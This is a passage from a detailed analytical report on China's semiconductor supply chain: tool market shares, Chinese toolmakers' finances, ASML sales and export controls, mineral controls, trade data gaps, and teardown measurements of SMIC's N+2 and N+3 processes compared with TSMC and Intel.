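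TSMC's main advantage is volume. IDC reports that TSMC has raised its capacity targets to 165,000 wafers a month for 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS, the packaging process that joins processors to HBM. Even so, customers had booked all of its 3 nm and 5 nm-class capacity in the second quarter of 2026. A rival with a good 2 nm process would need years of construction to match TSMC's capacity.

Part of this capacity is now in the United States. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production on a 4 nm process in late 2024, and Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from it in October 2025. TSMC plans to make 3 nm chips in a second Arizona factory from 2027. Arizona is therefore a generation or more behind Taiwan, but well ahead of China.

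Japan is trying to return to advanced manufacturing with Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with heavy government support. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM, showed working test transistors from its factory in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims to begin mass production in 2027. It hasn't yet shown that it can make millions of chips at a good yield, which Samsung and Intel have struggled to do.

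### Shares of the tool market

Chinese companies have gained ground faster in chipmaking tools than in advanced manufacturing. The most detailed figures come from CSET, which compared shares of world revenue for each type of tool in 2019 and 2024. It used data from TechInsights, which collects sales figures from toolmakers and fills gaps with public information and its own modelling.

| Type of tool | Leading suppliers, 2024 | China, 2024 | China's change since 2019 |
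|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | US 59%, Japan 29% | 11% | +9 points |
| Physical vapour deposition | US 86% | 10% | +9 points |
| Chemical vapour deposition | US 78% | 7% | +6 points |
| Atomic layer deposition | Foreign companies, over 99% | under 1% | no gain |
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | close to zero | close to zero |
| Testers for simple chips | China 69%, US 16% | 69% | +24 points |
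| Testers for complex processors | Foreign companies, about 95% | 5% | +5 points |

Physical vapour deposition knocks atoms off a solid block so that they settle on the wafer, while chemical vapour deposition grows a film from gases that react at the surface. China's share across all kinds of deposition rose from 2% to 7%. But China made no progress in atomic layer deposition, which matters a great deal to a country without EUV because fabs commonly use it to make the spacers in multi-patterning.

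China gained eight points in polishing tools, where the United States still has 60% of the market. Nearly all of the gain came in one year, when China's share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. It is more likely that Chinese fabs switched to a domestic supplier after the American controls of October 2022 than that the tools themselves improved, since engineers rarely improve a machine that quickly. The fabs could switch because polishing tools are less complex than most other chipmaking tools.

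In lithography, China had about 4% of the market for i-line machines, an old type that uses 365 nm light, and almost none of the market for other types. The Netherlands' share of the lithography market rose 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, and Japan's fell by about as much. These are shares of sales revenue, so each of ASML's very expensive EUV machines counts for far more than one of the cheaper machines that Nikon and Canon sell.

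A company's nationality can be misleading too. ETO, which publishes the data, assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. China and Japan each have 35% of the market for dry stripping tools, which remove leftover resist. The largest supplier is Mattson Technology, an American company that a Beijing state investor bought in 2016, so its sales count towards China's share. The market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching.

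*Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) adds CSET's figures for 2025. China had 12.6% of the market for polishing tools, 10.2% for etching and cleaning, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography. China's biggest gain, 2.8 percentage points, was in ion implanters, where it had lost share over the previous five years.

Chinese companies lost share in all the main kinds of packaging and test tools in 2025, though their sales of these tools may still have grown. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, sales of test equipment rose by a higher percentage that year than sales of the machines used in fabs. AI chips need long and demanding tests, so much of the new demand probably went to the Japanese and American companies that make the most advanced testers.

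### What Chinese toolmakers' accounts show

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes machines for etching, deposition, heat treatment, cleaning and several other steps. *短期利润承压不改中长期平台化优势* (Guo, Lyu and Wang, 2026), a note from the Chinese broker Huatai, reports that its 2025 revenue rose 32% to 39.35 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion), while its net profit fell 1.8% to 5.52 billion yuan. Some of the revenue comes from products other than chipmaking tools. A summary of Naura's annual report in China Securities Journal (2026) lists furnaces for the energy industry and electronic parts such as resistors and capacitors.

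The pattern continued in the first half of 2026, when Naura's revenue rose by 24.9% and its profit by only 5%, according to Webull. Naura spent 2.68 billion yuan on research and development, about 600 million more than a year earlier, which would reduce profit even at a company whose products were improving. Li (2026), in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth*, also points to a less healthy reason, weaker gross margins, which mean that Naura kept less of each sale after paying to make the machine.

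AMEC is more specialised and probably closer to the frontier. A former engineer at Lam Research and Applied Materials founded it, and its etching machines are reportedly used in 5 nm production (TrendForce, *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20*, 2026). Its revenue and profit both grew by more than 30% in 2025, which puts revenue at roughly 12 billion yuan, over five times the 2020 figure. AMEC also operates in Taiwan and South Korea, where customers are free to buy from its American rivals instead. Orders there would be better evidence of quality than orders from Chinese fabs that can't buy the American machines.

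Piotech concentrates on deposition. Its 2025 revenue was about 13 times its 2020 revenue, according to Tom's Hardware, although it was still a very small company in 2020. CSET found that Piotech won nearly all of its roughly 4% share of the chemical vapour deposition market in two years. It also sells machines for atomic layer deposition, the type of deposition in which China is weakest. *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) lists advanced packaging and memory among the uses of Piotech's tools.

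Hwatsing accounts for almost all of China's progress in polishing. It grew out of research at Tsinghua University, whose holding company set it up with the Tianjin city government in 2013. SMIC, Hua Hong, YMTC and CXMT all use its machines. Although Hwatsing is dominant among Chinese polishing companies, it is a fairly small business. Its 2024 revenue was about 3.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of Naura's 2025 revenue.

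Growth rates understate the gap between Chinese toolmakers and their larger foreign rivals. 24/7 Wall St. puts average revenue growth in 2025 at 30.5% for leading Chinese toolmakers and 9.3% for leading foreign ones. But ASML's 17% growth added about $4 billion to its sales, while Naura's 32% added about $1.3 billion. Results among the foreign companies also ranged widely, from a 1.6% fall at Applied Materials to a 28.4% rise at Lam Research, which competes directly with Naura and AMEC.

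Profits have been harder to increase. Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*, examined the accounts of ten listed Chinese toolmakers for the first half of 2026. Nine increased their revenue, by 13.9% to 49.1%, but most did not improve their gross margins. The two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment, which is a reason to be wary of headlines such as ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese Chip Toolmakers Post 400% Profit Surge* (2026).

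Competition inside China explains much of the squeeze on margins. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that local companies were undercutting each other to win orders from fabs that used to buy foreign tools. An industry association official also complained of dozens of companies with nearly identical products in Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026). In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of Naura, YMTC and Empyrean jointly called China's tool industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They had a reason to stress its weakness, because they were asking for consolidation and public money, but the falling margins support their description.

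None of this has reduced demand. Foreign toolmakers are so busy that customers may wait up to 24 months for a machine, according to ChinaTechNews.com, and Chinese companies can deliver sooner. Some buyers will choose a Chinese tool because it is available, whatever they think of its quality. *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that late component deliveries could delay revenue from these orders.

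### The claim that Chinese toolmakers outsell KLA

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* states below its headline that China's toolmakers "now outsell KLA in etch and deposition". The article cites a ranking by total sales that puts one Chinese company, Naura, fifth in the world and ahead of KLA. It gives no combined sales figure for any group of Chinese companies or products.

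The claim is true for etching and deposition alone, but unremarkable, because KLA mostly makes inspection and measuring tools. Those tools brought in $3.3 billion in the quarter to June 2026, according to OpenCapital, while the small division that includes KLA's etching and deposition machines had sales of about $160 million. Naura and AMEC each had around 5% of the dry etching market in 2024, or over $900 million, so either company could outsell that division with its etching machines alone.

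The claim that Naura ranks ahead of KLA is wrong for total sales. KLA's revenue in the year to June 2026 was $13.58 billion, as I-Connect007 reported, about two and a half times Naura's in 2025. Naura and AMEC together had revenue of only about $7 billion. Financial News (2026), summarising a report in the Nikkei newspaper, attributes the ranking to GlobalNet, a Japanese research firm. GlobalNet could put Naura ahead only by leaving out more than half of KLA's sales. TechInsights still ranks KLA fifth for 2025, with the top five unchanged from 2024.

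### What sales figures leave out

Even accurate sales figures are published late. Chinese toolmakers generally record a sale once the customer has accepted the machine, which can be months after delivery, and CSET published its 2025 shares in September 2026. If a fab starts testing a new machine today and accepts it next year, the sale may not appear in CSET's data until the year after that. The figures could therefore miss the early stages of a breakthrough.

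Revenue is also a poor measure of what a machine can do. An etching tool for a 28 nm fab and one for a 5 nm fab count equally if they cost the same. Price cuts, meanwhile, make a company's share of revenue understate its share of machines sold. If Chinese machines sell for a third less than similar foreign ones, a Chinese company with 10% of the revenue has sold about 14% of the machines.

CSET's data leaves out tools that a group of companies builds only for its own use. This could matter a lot for Huawei, which has close ties to a network of chip and tool companies. The best known is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company that showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, covering etching, deposition, measurement and testing. Tom's Hardware reported that it had more than 10 billion yuan in orders by that September. That is about a quarter of Naura's 2025 revenue, so if much of it goes to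 Huawei's own network, CSET's data would noticeably understate China's tool industry. However, orders may not become deliveries, and a company can show a tool at a fair long before a fab can rely on it.

Finally, CSET's data do not record where each tool was sold. Chinese fabs bought roughly two fifths of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2024, so a toolmaker that won a fifth of their orders and sold nothing abroad would have about 8% of the world market. If Chinese fabs then cut their purchases to 30% of the world total, the toolmaker's world share would drop to 6% even if it still won a fifth of their orders. Chinese purchases fell in 2025 while the world market grew, yet Chinese companies gained world share in etching and deposition. Unless they sold much more abroad, they must have replaced foreign tools at home faster than their world shares suggest.

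## What trade records show about China's dependence on foreign tools

Chinese factories depend on imports most heavily in lithography. According to AI Futures Project, China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. That figure probably covers only immersion machines, because ASML's *Annual Report 2025* shows that 59% of the 418 lithography machines the company sold in 2024, or almost 250, went to China. Many of these were "dry" machines, which have air between the lens and the wafer and print coarser layers.

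The 59% figure comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report based on an 11-month inquiry by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which studies competition with the party. Less reliable figures also circulate. Tom's Hardware had to correct the headline of its 2023 article *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* because 600 was ASML's target for yearly output worldwide.

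China imported a record $51.1 billion of chipmaking tools in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Japan is the largest source. It supplied $14.3 billion of tools in 2024, about 30% of the total, according to customs data cited in TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025).

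### Buying ahead of the rules

China's imports of chipmaking tools tended to jump shortly before new export controls took effect. In the first seven months of 2023, with Dutch controls due on 1 September, imports of Dutch lithography machines rose 65% to $2.58 billion. South China Morning Post (2023) reported that July's imports were nearly eight times those of a year earlier. Imports of Japanese tools also grew unusually fast that July, when Japan's controls began, but DigiTimes found equally strong growth in December, five months later.

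ASML could ship the newly controlled machines under its existing licences until the end of 2023. That November, China imported 16 Dutch machines for $762.7 million, or about $48 million each, according to Evertiq. The average price had been about $14 million in 2022. In January and February 2024, China imported 32 machines for $1.057 billion, or about $33 million each, according to customs figures in TrendForce (2024). The fall in price suggests that Chinese chipmakers had taken delivery of the most capable machines before the licences expired.

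Deliveries are a poor guide to when customers decided to buy. ASML's lead time in 2023 was about 18 months, according to TechNode's *China’s chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023). A machine that arrived in November 2023 was probably ordered in the spring or summer of 2022, before the first broad American controls. ASML's chief executive told investors that the high Chinese sales of 2023 and 2024 came partly from a backlog of 2022 orders, according to the South China Morning Post. Some customers may have ordered early because they feared future controls, but a shortage of machines had also delayed their deliveries.

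The rules changed which machines China bought. The House committee found that China's orders for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, two of its best immersion machines, fell to zero in 2024, while its orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled from 2023. The older machine can still make 7 nm chips with multi-patterning.

### ASML's sales to China

Published figures for China's share of ASML's business often seem to conflict because they measure different things. "Net system sales" covers new machines, while "total net sales" adds servicing and upgrades, which brought in a quarter of ASML's revenue in 2025. Some sources count the number of machines instead of revenue.

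| Period | China's share of machine sales | China's share of total sales | China's share of machines sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | 29% (as reported) | 44% |
| 2024 | 41% | 36% | 59% |
| 2025 | 33% | about 30% (estimate) | |
| First half of 2026 | | about 16% | |

China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 41% in 2024, according to Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*, to 33% in 2025, according to TrendForce, which cites ASML's presentation. Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026) shows a smaller fall, from 36% to 33%, because it compares a share of total revenue in 2024 with a share of machine sales in 2025. It labels both as shares of total revenue, along with a figure of 29% for 2023 that may also be a share of machine sales. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* calls the 41% a share of units, but China's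 share of units was much higher because ASML sells its expensive EUV machines only outside China.

China's share of ASML's total revenue in 2025 can be estimated from 2024 figures. ASML's sales in China were €10.2 billion in 2024, according to figures in Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)*. About €8.9 billion of that came from machines and the remaining €1.3 billion from servicing and upgrades, which was a fifth of ASML's worldwide revenue from such work. If China also accounted for a fifth of servicing and upgrade revenue in 2025, ASML's total sales there were about €9.7 billion, or 30% of its revenue.

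The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) puts China at roughly 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026. China's share has halved, even if that figure is a share of machine sales rather than net sales. ASML's revenue from China has probably fallen by less, because AI has raised the company's sales everywhere else. In January 2026, ASML expected China to provide about 20% of the year's €34 billion to €39 billion in sales, which would put sales to China 20% to 30% below their 2025 level.

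ASML has underestimated Chinese demand before. It forecast that China would make up 14% of its sales in 2023 and about 25% in 2025, and both forecasts were too low. Sales figures alone can't show whether the 2026 decline means that chipmakers have enough machines for now, that the rules are blocking purchases, or that domestic machines have begun to replace ASML's.

### What the House committee found

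The committee obtained sales data from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These five companies have 80% to 85% of the world market for chipmaking tools. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in 2024, two thirds more than in 2022, and provided 39% of their revenue. The share ranged from 36% at ASML and Applied Materials to 44% at Tokyo Electron, according to TrendForce.

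State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the five toolmakers' Chinese revenue. The inquiry also examined "restricted" companies, meaning those on any of three American lists. The Commerce Department's Entity List requires suppliers to get a licence, the Treasury's list limits investment, and the Pentagon's list covers companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already restricted, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion.

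The committee concluded that American companies were giving up sales that foreign companies then made. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, had warned that the rules would push China towards suppliers in other countries. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of this shift than ASML's, because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. ASML has no American rival in lithography, so most of its sales did not come at an American company's expense.

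Lam's accounts point to a different weakness. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to the larger group of companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies, some with links to Huawei, were buying in place of blacklisted ones. That is plausible, but a new fab needs a lot of equipment whoever backs it, so sales could have risen without any such substitution.

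The US Commerce Department approved many sales. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and the department approved 110 and refused 22. The committee thinks these approvals were very likely for less advanced tools. It was arguing for tighter controls and did not look for illegal sales. Its totals come from the companies' own accounts, so they are stronger evidence than its inferences about who was buying for whom.

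### What the current rules allow

The United States restricts sales of more than three dozen types of tool to anyone in China. Fabs use these tools only for advanced chips, which the rules define as logic chips of 16/14 nm or below, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and dense DRAM. For most other tools, the rules depend on the customer. Suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the Entity List or fabs that make advanced chips, but can sell freely to other Chinese fabs. Many etching, deposition and cleaning tools work at both 28 nm and 7 nm, so these customer-based rules rely on knowing who will actually use the tools.

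The Netherlands blocks EUV sales to China and requires licences for ASML's immersion machines. It partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in late 2023, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). In September 2024 it replaced Washington as the licensing authority for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to van Gerven's *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (2024). Some Chinese fabs can still buy the NXT:1980i. Japan requires licences to export tools for advanced chips. Both countries also restrict sales of some tools to particular customers, but neither had matched the American limits on restricted companies when the committee reported in 2025.

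Servicing matters because these machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. Americans need a licence to service equipment at restricted fabs that make advanced chips. ASML can do much of its servicing from the Netherlands or its repair centre in Beijing, but it applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and two Huawei-linked fabs, SwaySure and SiEn. None of the applications the committee saw had been approved.

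The US government could extend its rules to most of these foreign sales. Its foreign direct product rule lets it control tools made abroad if they contain chips made with American technology, and the committee says this covers any foreign chipmaking tool. But the current version exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

The MATCH Act would put pressure on allies to close these gaps and, according to AI Futures Project, is meant to stop sales of the NXT:1980i. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed in early December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 9 December it was in the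 House's final version of the defence bill, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days (2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Nvidia, with White House support, had got another chip measure removed from the previous year's defence bill.

### How much Chinese fabs buy at home

The committee puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. More recent shares can be estimated from world sales:

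share of the Chinese market = share of world sales × fraction sold in China / China's share of world purchases

Chinese companies had 11% of world dry-etching sales in 2024. China accounted for 42% of world spending on chipmaking equipment that year, according to Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025). If Chinese companies sold nearly all their etching tools at home, they had about 26% of the Chinese market (11% divided by 42%). If they sold a tenth abroad, they had about 24%. The larger uncertainty is that the 42% covers all chipmaking tools, and China's share of etching purchases may differ. If Chinese fabs bought half of the world's etching tools, Chinese companies' share of the home market would be 22%.

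The same calculation gives about 17% for deposition in 2024 and 26% in 2025, when China's share of world purchases was about 37%. For lithography, it gives about 0.5% in 2025. An executive who supplies major Chinese chipmakers told Nikkei Asia that most production lines still used ASML or Nikon machines.

The committee's 14% may be too high. The committee also puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market at 3.2% in 2023, when China accounted for 34% of world purchases by Silverado's count. That would imply that Chinese toolmakers held only about 9% of their home market, so the 14% and 3.2% figures probably use different definitions of the market.

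Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers to use domestic machines for at least half the equipment in new capacity, though the government had not published such a rule. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives has proposed that the five-year plan to 2030 aim for stable 14 nm production with domestic tools, plus a trial 7 nm line.

YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, has gone further than most Chinese chipmakers in replacing foreign tools. It reportedly got about half of its tools from American companies in 2022, the year the US put it on the Entity List, and has since moved to mainly domestic ones. Foreign toolmakers did not lose its business at once. All five in the House inquiry counted it among their 30 largest Chinese customers for 2022 to 2024. Foreign tools are also easier to replace in flash memory than in processors, because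 flash makers increase storage capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which demands excellent etching and deposition but less of the fine lithography that China lacks.

### Parts and materials

A Chinese machine counts as domestic even if the parts that are hardest to make come from abroad. An atomic layer deposition tool, for example, needs valves that release tiny doses of gas thousands of times without leaking or shedding particles. A lithography machine needs a stable laser and nearly perfect lenses. If a foreign supplier stops selling such a part, the toolmaker has to find a substitute and repeat the testing with its customers.

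Optics are especially hard to replace. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors, and ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would effectively have to stop doing business. Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. ASML's contracts also stop its main suppliers from selling EUV components to others. Chinese developers have reportedly bought second-hand parts through intermediary companies. Those parts may be enough for a prototype, but it would be hard to build many machines from them.

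China is also weak in photoresist. Each resist has to react to a particular wavelength. Advanced DUV resists work with krypton fluoride lasers (248 nm) or argon fluoride lasers (193 nm), which immersion machines also use. AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of these resists below 1% and says that research on EUV resists has barely begun. A Chinese fab that replaced every foreign machine could therefore still depend on Japan for photoresist.

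A stockpile of resist would not solve this for long because the chemicals degrade in storage. Chinese companies are trying to make their own. Cornerstone, a subsidiary of the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier, began producing chipmaking chemicals such as photoresist in 2022. Another SiCarrier subsidiary, ZETOP, makes advanced optical equipment. The House committee wants tighter limits on sales of toolmaking components to China.

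### China's controls on minerals

Other countries depend on China for several minerals. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, much of its germanium and most of its refined rare earths. Gallium is used in radio and power chips, germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses, and rare earths in strong magnets, including those that move wafers inside lithography machines. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, so if China cut off supplies, they would be affected mainly through the machines and power equipment they need.

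China began licensing gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after Washington extended its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States, though it has since suspended the ban. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and magnets made from them. The US later lifted its licence requirement for chip design software in return for new magnet licences.

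China can also put pressure on other countries by restricting exports of ordinary chips. In autumn 2025 it stopped exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company, after the Dutch government intervened in the company. China agreed to resume them after talks between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026).

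Such measures become less effective if buyers find other suppliers. Gallium, for instance, is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, so other countries could produce more of it. But that takes time and investment, and Chinese producers can undercut newcomers on price.

### What trade records miss

Customs data greatly understate China's purchases from American companies. China imported only about $2 billion of chipmaking tools directly from the United States in 2025, the least since 2017, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Yet TrendForce reports that the three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years. Some of that revenue was for servicing, and some came from foreign-owned fabs in China. But American toolmakers also build many machines in Southeast Asia. China's tool imports from Singapore rose to $5.7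 billion in 2025, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

Analysts disagree even about direct imports. Silverado puts the US share of China's tool imports in 2025 at 9%, which would be about $4.6 billion, more than twice the other figure. The estimates include different customs codes, which could partly explain the gap. According to the notes to an edition of *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* with 2023 data, the codes leave out some chipmaking tools, while the totals include $244 million of Chinese goods returning to China.

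Resale is harder to trace. Silverado found that China's imports from countries outside its top five suppliers rose 28% in 2025. Some of these imports may be second-hand or may have taken an indirect route to avoid controls, but toolmakers have factories in many countries, so others may be ordinary shipments. Inside China, a company can sell a machine to another fab without creating an import record. Fabs can also upgrade older DUV machines with grey-market parts, which adds capability without adding a machine to the trade statistics.

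An imported machine may sit in storage for years, or engineers may take it apart to learn how it works. Even when it is used in production, the import record doesn't show which chips it makes. A fab can buy an NXT:1980i for 28 nm production and later use it for 7 nm chips.

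## What teardowns show about Chinese chips

A finished chip carries physical traces of how a factory made it. Analysts can buy a Huawei phone, cut open its processor and measure the transistors and wires inside. Much of the public evidence on Chinese processors comes from TechInsights in Ottawa and from SemiAnalysis, which has opened a laboratory in Oregon to compete with TechInsights.

### How a teardown works

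The laboratory takes the chip out of the device and X-rays the package to see how its parts fit together. It then removes the memory stacked on the processor and photographs the bare die. The photograph, called a die shot, shows which areas hold processor cores, graphics units and cache (fast memory on the die itself).

Single transistors are too small to measure this way, so the laboratory cuts slices thin enough for electrons to pass through and examines them in a transmission electron microscope. Each transistor in these processors has one or more fins, thin upright walls of silicon that carry the current, and a gate that crosses the fins and switches the current on and off. One slice runs across the fins and another across the gates. Together they show the spacing of the fins, the gates and the metal lines in each wiring layer.

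Analysts identify the materials in the slice from the X-rays it gives off. Sometimes they find that they have cut in the wrong place. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), SemiAnalysis's first report from the new laboratory, describes a slice meant for the graphics units that showed a strange pattern of fins because it had hit a block of memory next to them.

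Transistor density follows from two of the measurements. Designers build logic out of standard cells, small blocks that sit in rows of equal height. If H is the height of a cell and P is the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, density depends on P × H. Ahmad and Wagner average two common cells, giving a weight of 60% to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, which stores one bit. With 4 transistors in a logic gate three pitches wide, and 32 in a flip-flop 19 pitches wide, the average is

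density = 0.6 × 4 / (3 × P × H) + 0.4 × 32 / (19 × P × H) ≈ 1.47 / (P × H)

For SMIC's N+3 process, P is 57 nm and H is 228 nm, which gives the density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre that SemiAnalysis published. A designer could reach this density by packing the cells edge to edge, but real chips need room for wiring and control circuits. The largest cache on the Huawei chip that SemiAnalysis examined reaches only 66% of the theoretical density for its type of memory cell.

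### SMIC's processes from N+1 to N+3

Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. TSMC made Huawei's last flagship phone chip of that period, the Kirin 9000, on N5, a 5 nm process. American export controls then cut Huawei off from TSMC. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips made on a process called N+1. In August 2023 TechInsights found a chip made on the second generation of that process, N+2, in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

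SMIC stayed on N+2 for two more years. When Huawei launched a laptop in May 2025, its processor was rumoured to use a new 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that the chip was still made on N+2. The third generation, N+3, appeared that December in the Kirin 9030, the processor of the Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology, but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

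SemiAnalysis compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, an improved 7 nm process. Most of the N+2 column below is calculated from the percentage changes that Ahmad and Wagner give, and its density is calculated from the formula.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
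| Pitch of next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A cell is 18% smaller in N+3 than in N+2. Die shots allow a rough check, because Huawei kept one of its processor cores almost unchanged between the two generations. That core shrank by about 22%, and Ahmad and Wagner attribute the additional shrinkage to a better layout.

So the 2025 chip is still less dense than the one TSMC made for Huawei in 2020. This is easy to miss if you go by process names. TechInsights called N+3 a 5 nm process in June 2025, before it had seen a chip made with it. A week after TechInsights measured one, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described performance "approaching 5nm-class technology". The measured dimensions put N+3 closer to 6 nm.

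### The comparison with Intel

The most quoted result of the SemiAnalysis teardown is that N+3 has a minimum metal pitch of 32.5 nm, while Intel's Panther Lake, made on the much newer 18A process, has 36 nm. The comparison is correct but is weak evidence of which process is better.

Both numbers describe M0, the metal layer whose short lines connect transistors inside a single cell. M0 pitch is not in the density formula, so reducing it raises density only if engineers use the finer lines to make the cell shorter. From N+2 to N+3, SMIC reduced the M0 pitch by 19% but the cell height by only 9.5%, because it also increased the number of M0 lines between a cell's power rails from four to five.

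Intel did not need the finest lines. Its 18A process can print M0 at 32 nm, but it also delivers power through the back of the wafer, which frees the front for signals. Intel says this raises density by roughly 10% and allows wider spacing on the front, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* notes that 18A also has a newer kind of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides instead of straddling a fin.

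N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's 18A, which can fit about 60% more transistors into the same area.

SMIC's finest lines were also harder to make. At 32.5 nm, the M0 layer of N+3 is too dense for double patterning with DUV light, which is enough for the same layer of TSMC's N6. The line widths on N+3 are consistent with quadruple patterning. Microscope images show some of the difficulty, since the M0 trenches taper more towards the bottom than those in the layers above. SMIC did better with its fins, which are taller and narrower than TSMC's and so give the gate better control of the current. Their height is 9.5 times their width, compared with 7.8 times on N6. These ratios come from only a few slices, so the difference between them is more meaningful than the exact values.

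The larger gap is in energy use. The fastest core of the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt, or more than five times as much per unit of energy. Some of this gap comes from Apple's better core design, and a teardown can't cleanly separate the effects of design and manufacturing. But even with a better design, Huawei would still be using transistors that need a higher voltage to run at a given speed.

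### How N+3 compares with the newest processes

| Process | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|
| SMIC N+3 | 113 |
| TSMC N5, Samsung SF4 | about 138 |
| Intel 18A, high-performance cells | about 164 |
| Intel 18A, high-density cells | about 183 |
| TSMC N3P | 224 |
| TSMC N2 | about 236 |

The N3P figure comes from Epoch AI. The N2 figure is SemiAnalysis's total of 460 million for an AMD chip that stacks an N2 die on an N3P die, minus the N3P die's share. Samsung's SF4 is a 4 nm-class process, two generations older than the process used for its Exynos 2600.

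One process can have several densities, because a foundry offers different cells for speed and for compactness. *MediaTek Dimensity 9500* (Kurnal, 2025), a set of die photographs and measurements, gives a range of 157 to 215 million transistors per square millimeter for TSMC's N3. Comparing one company's compact cells with another's fast ones can therefore make the gap look a third larger or smaller. Even N3's fast cells are much denser than N+3's, though, and SemiAnalysis found only one kind of logic cell in the Kirin 9030.

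Ahmad and Wagner also estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could match the density of TSMC's N5 without EUV, at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, if it returned to four M0 lines per cell and reduced the gate pitch to 54 nm. At least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning. They consider each change plausible but expect the combination to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to move to N+4 with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, about eight years after N5 reached Huawei's phones.

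### Stacking two dies

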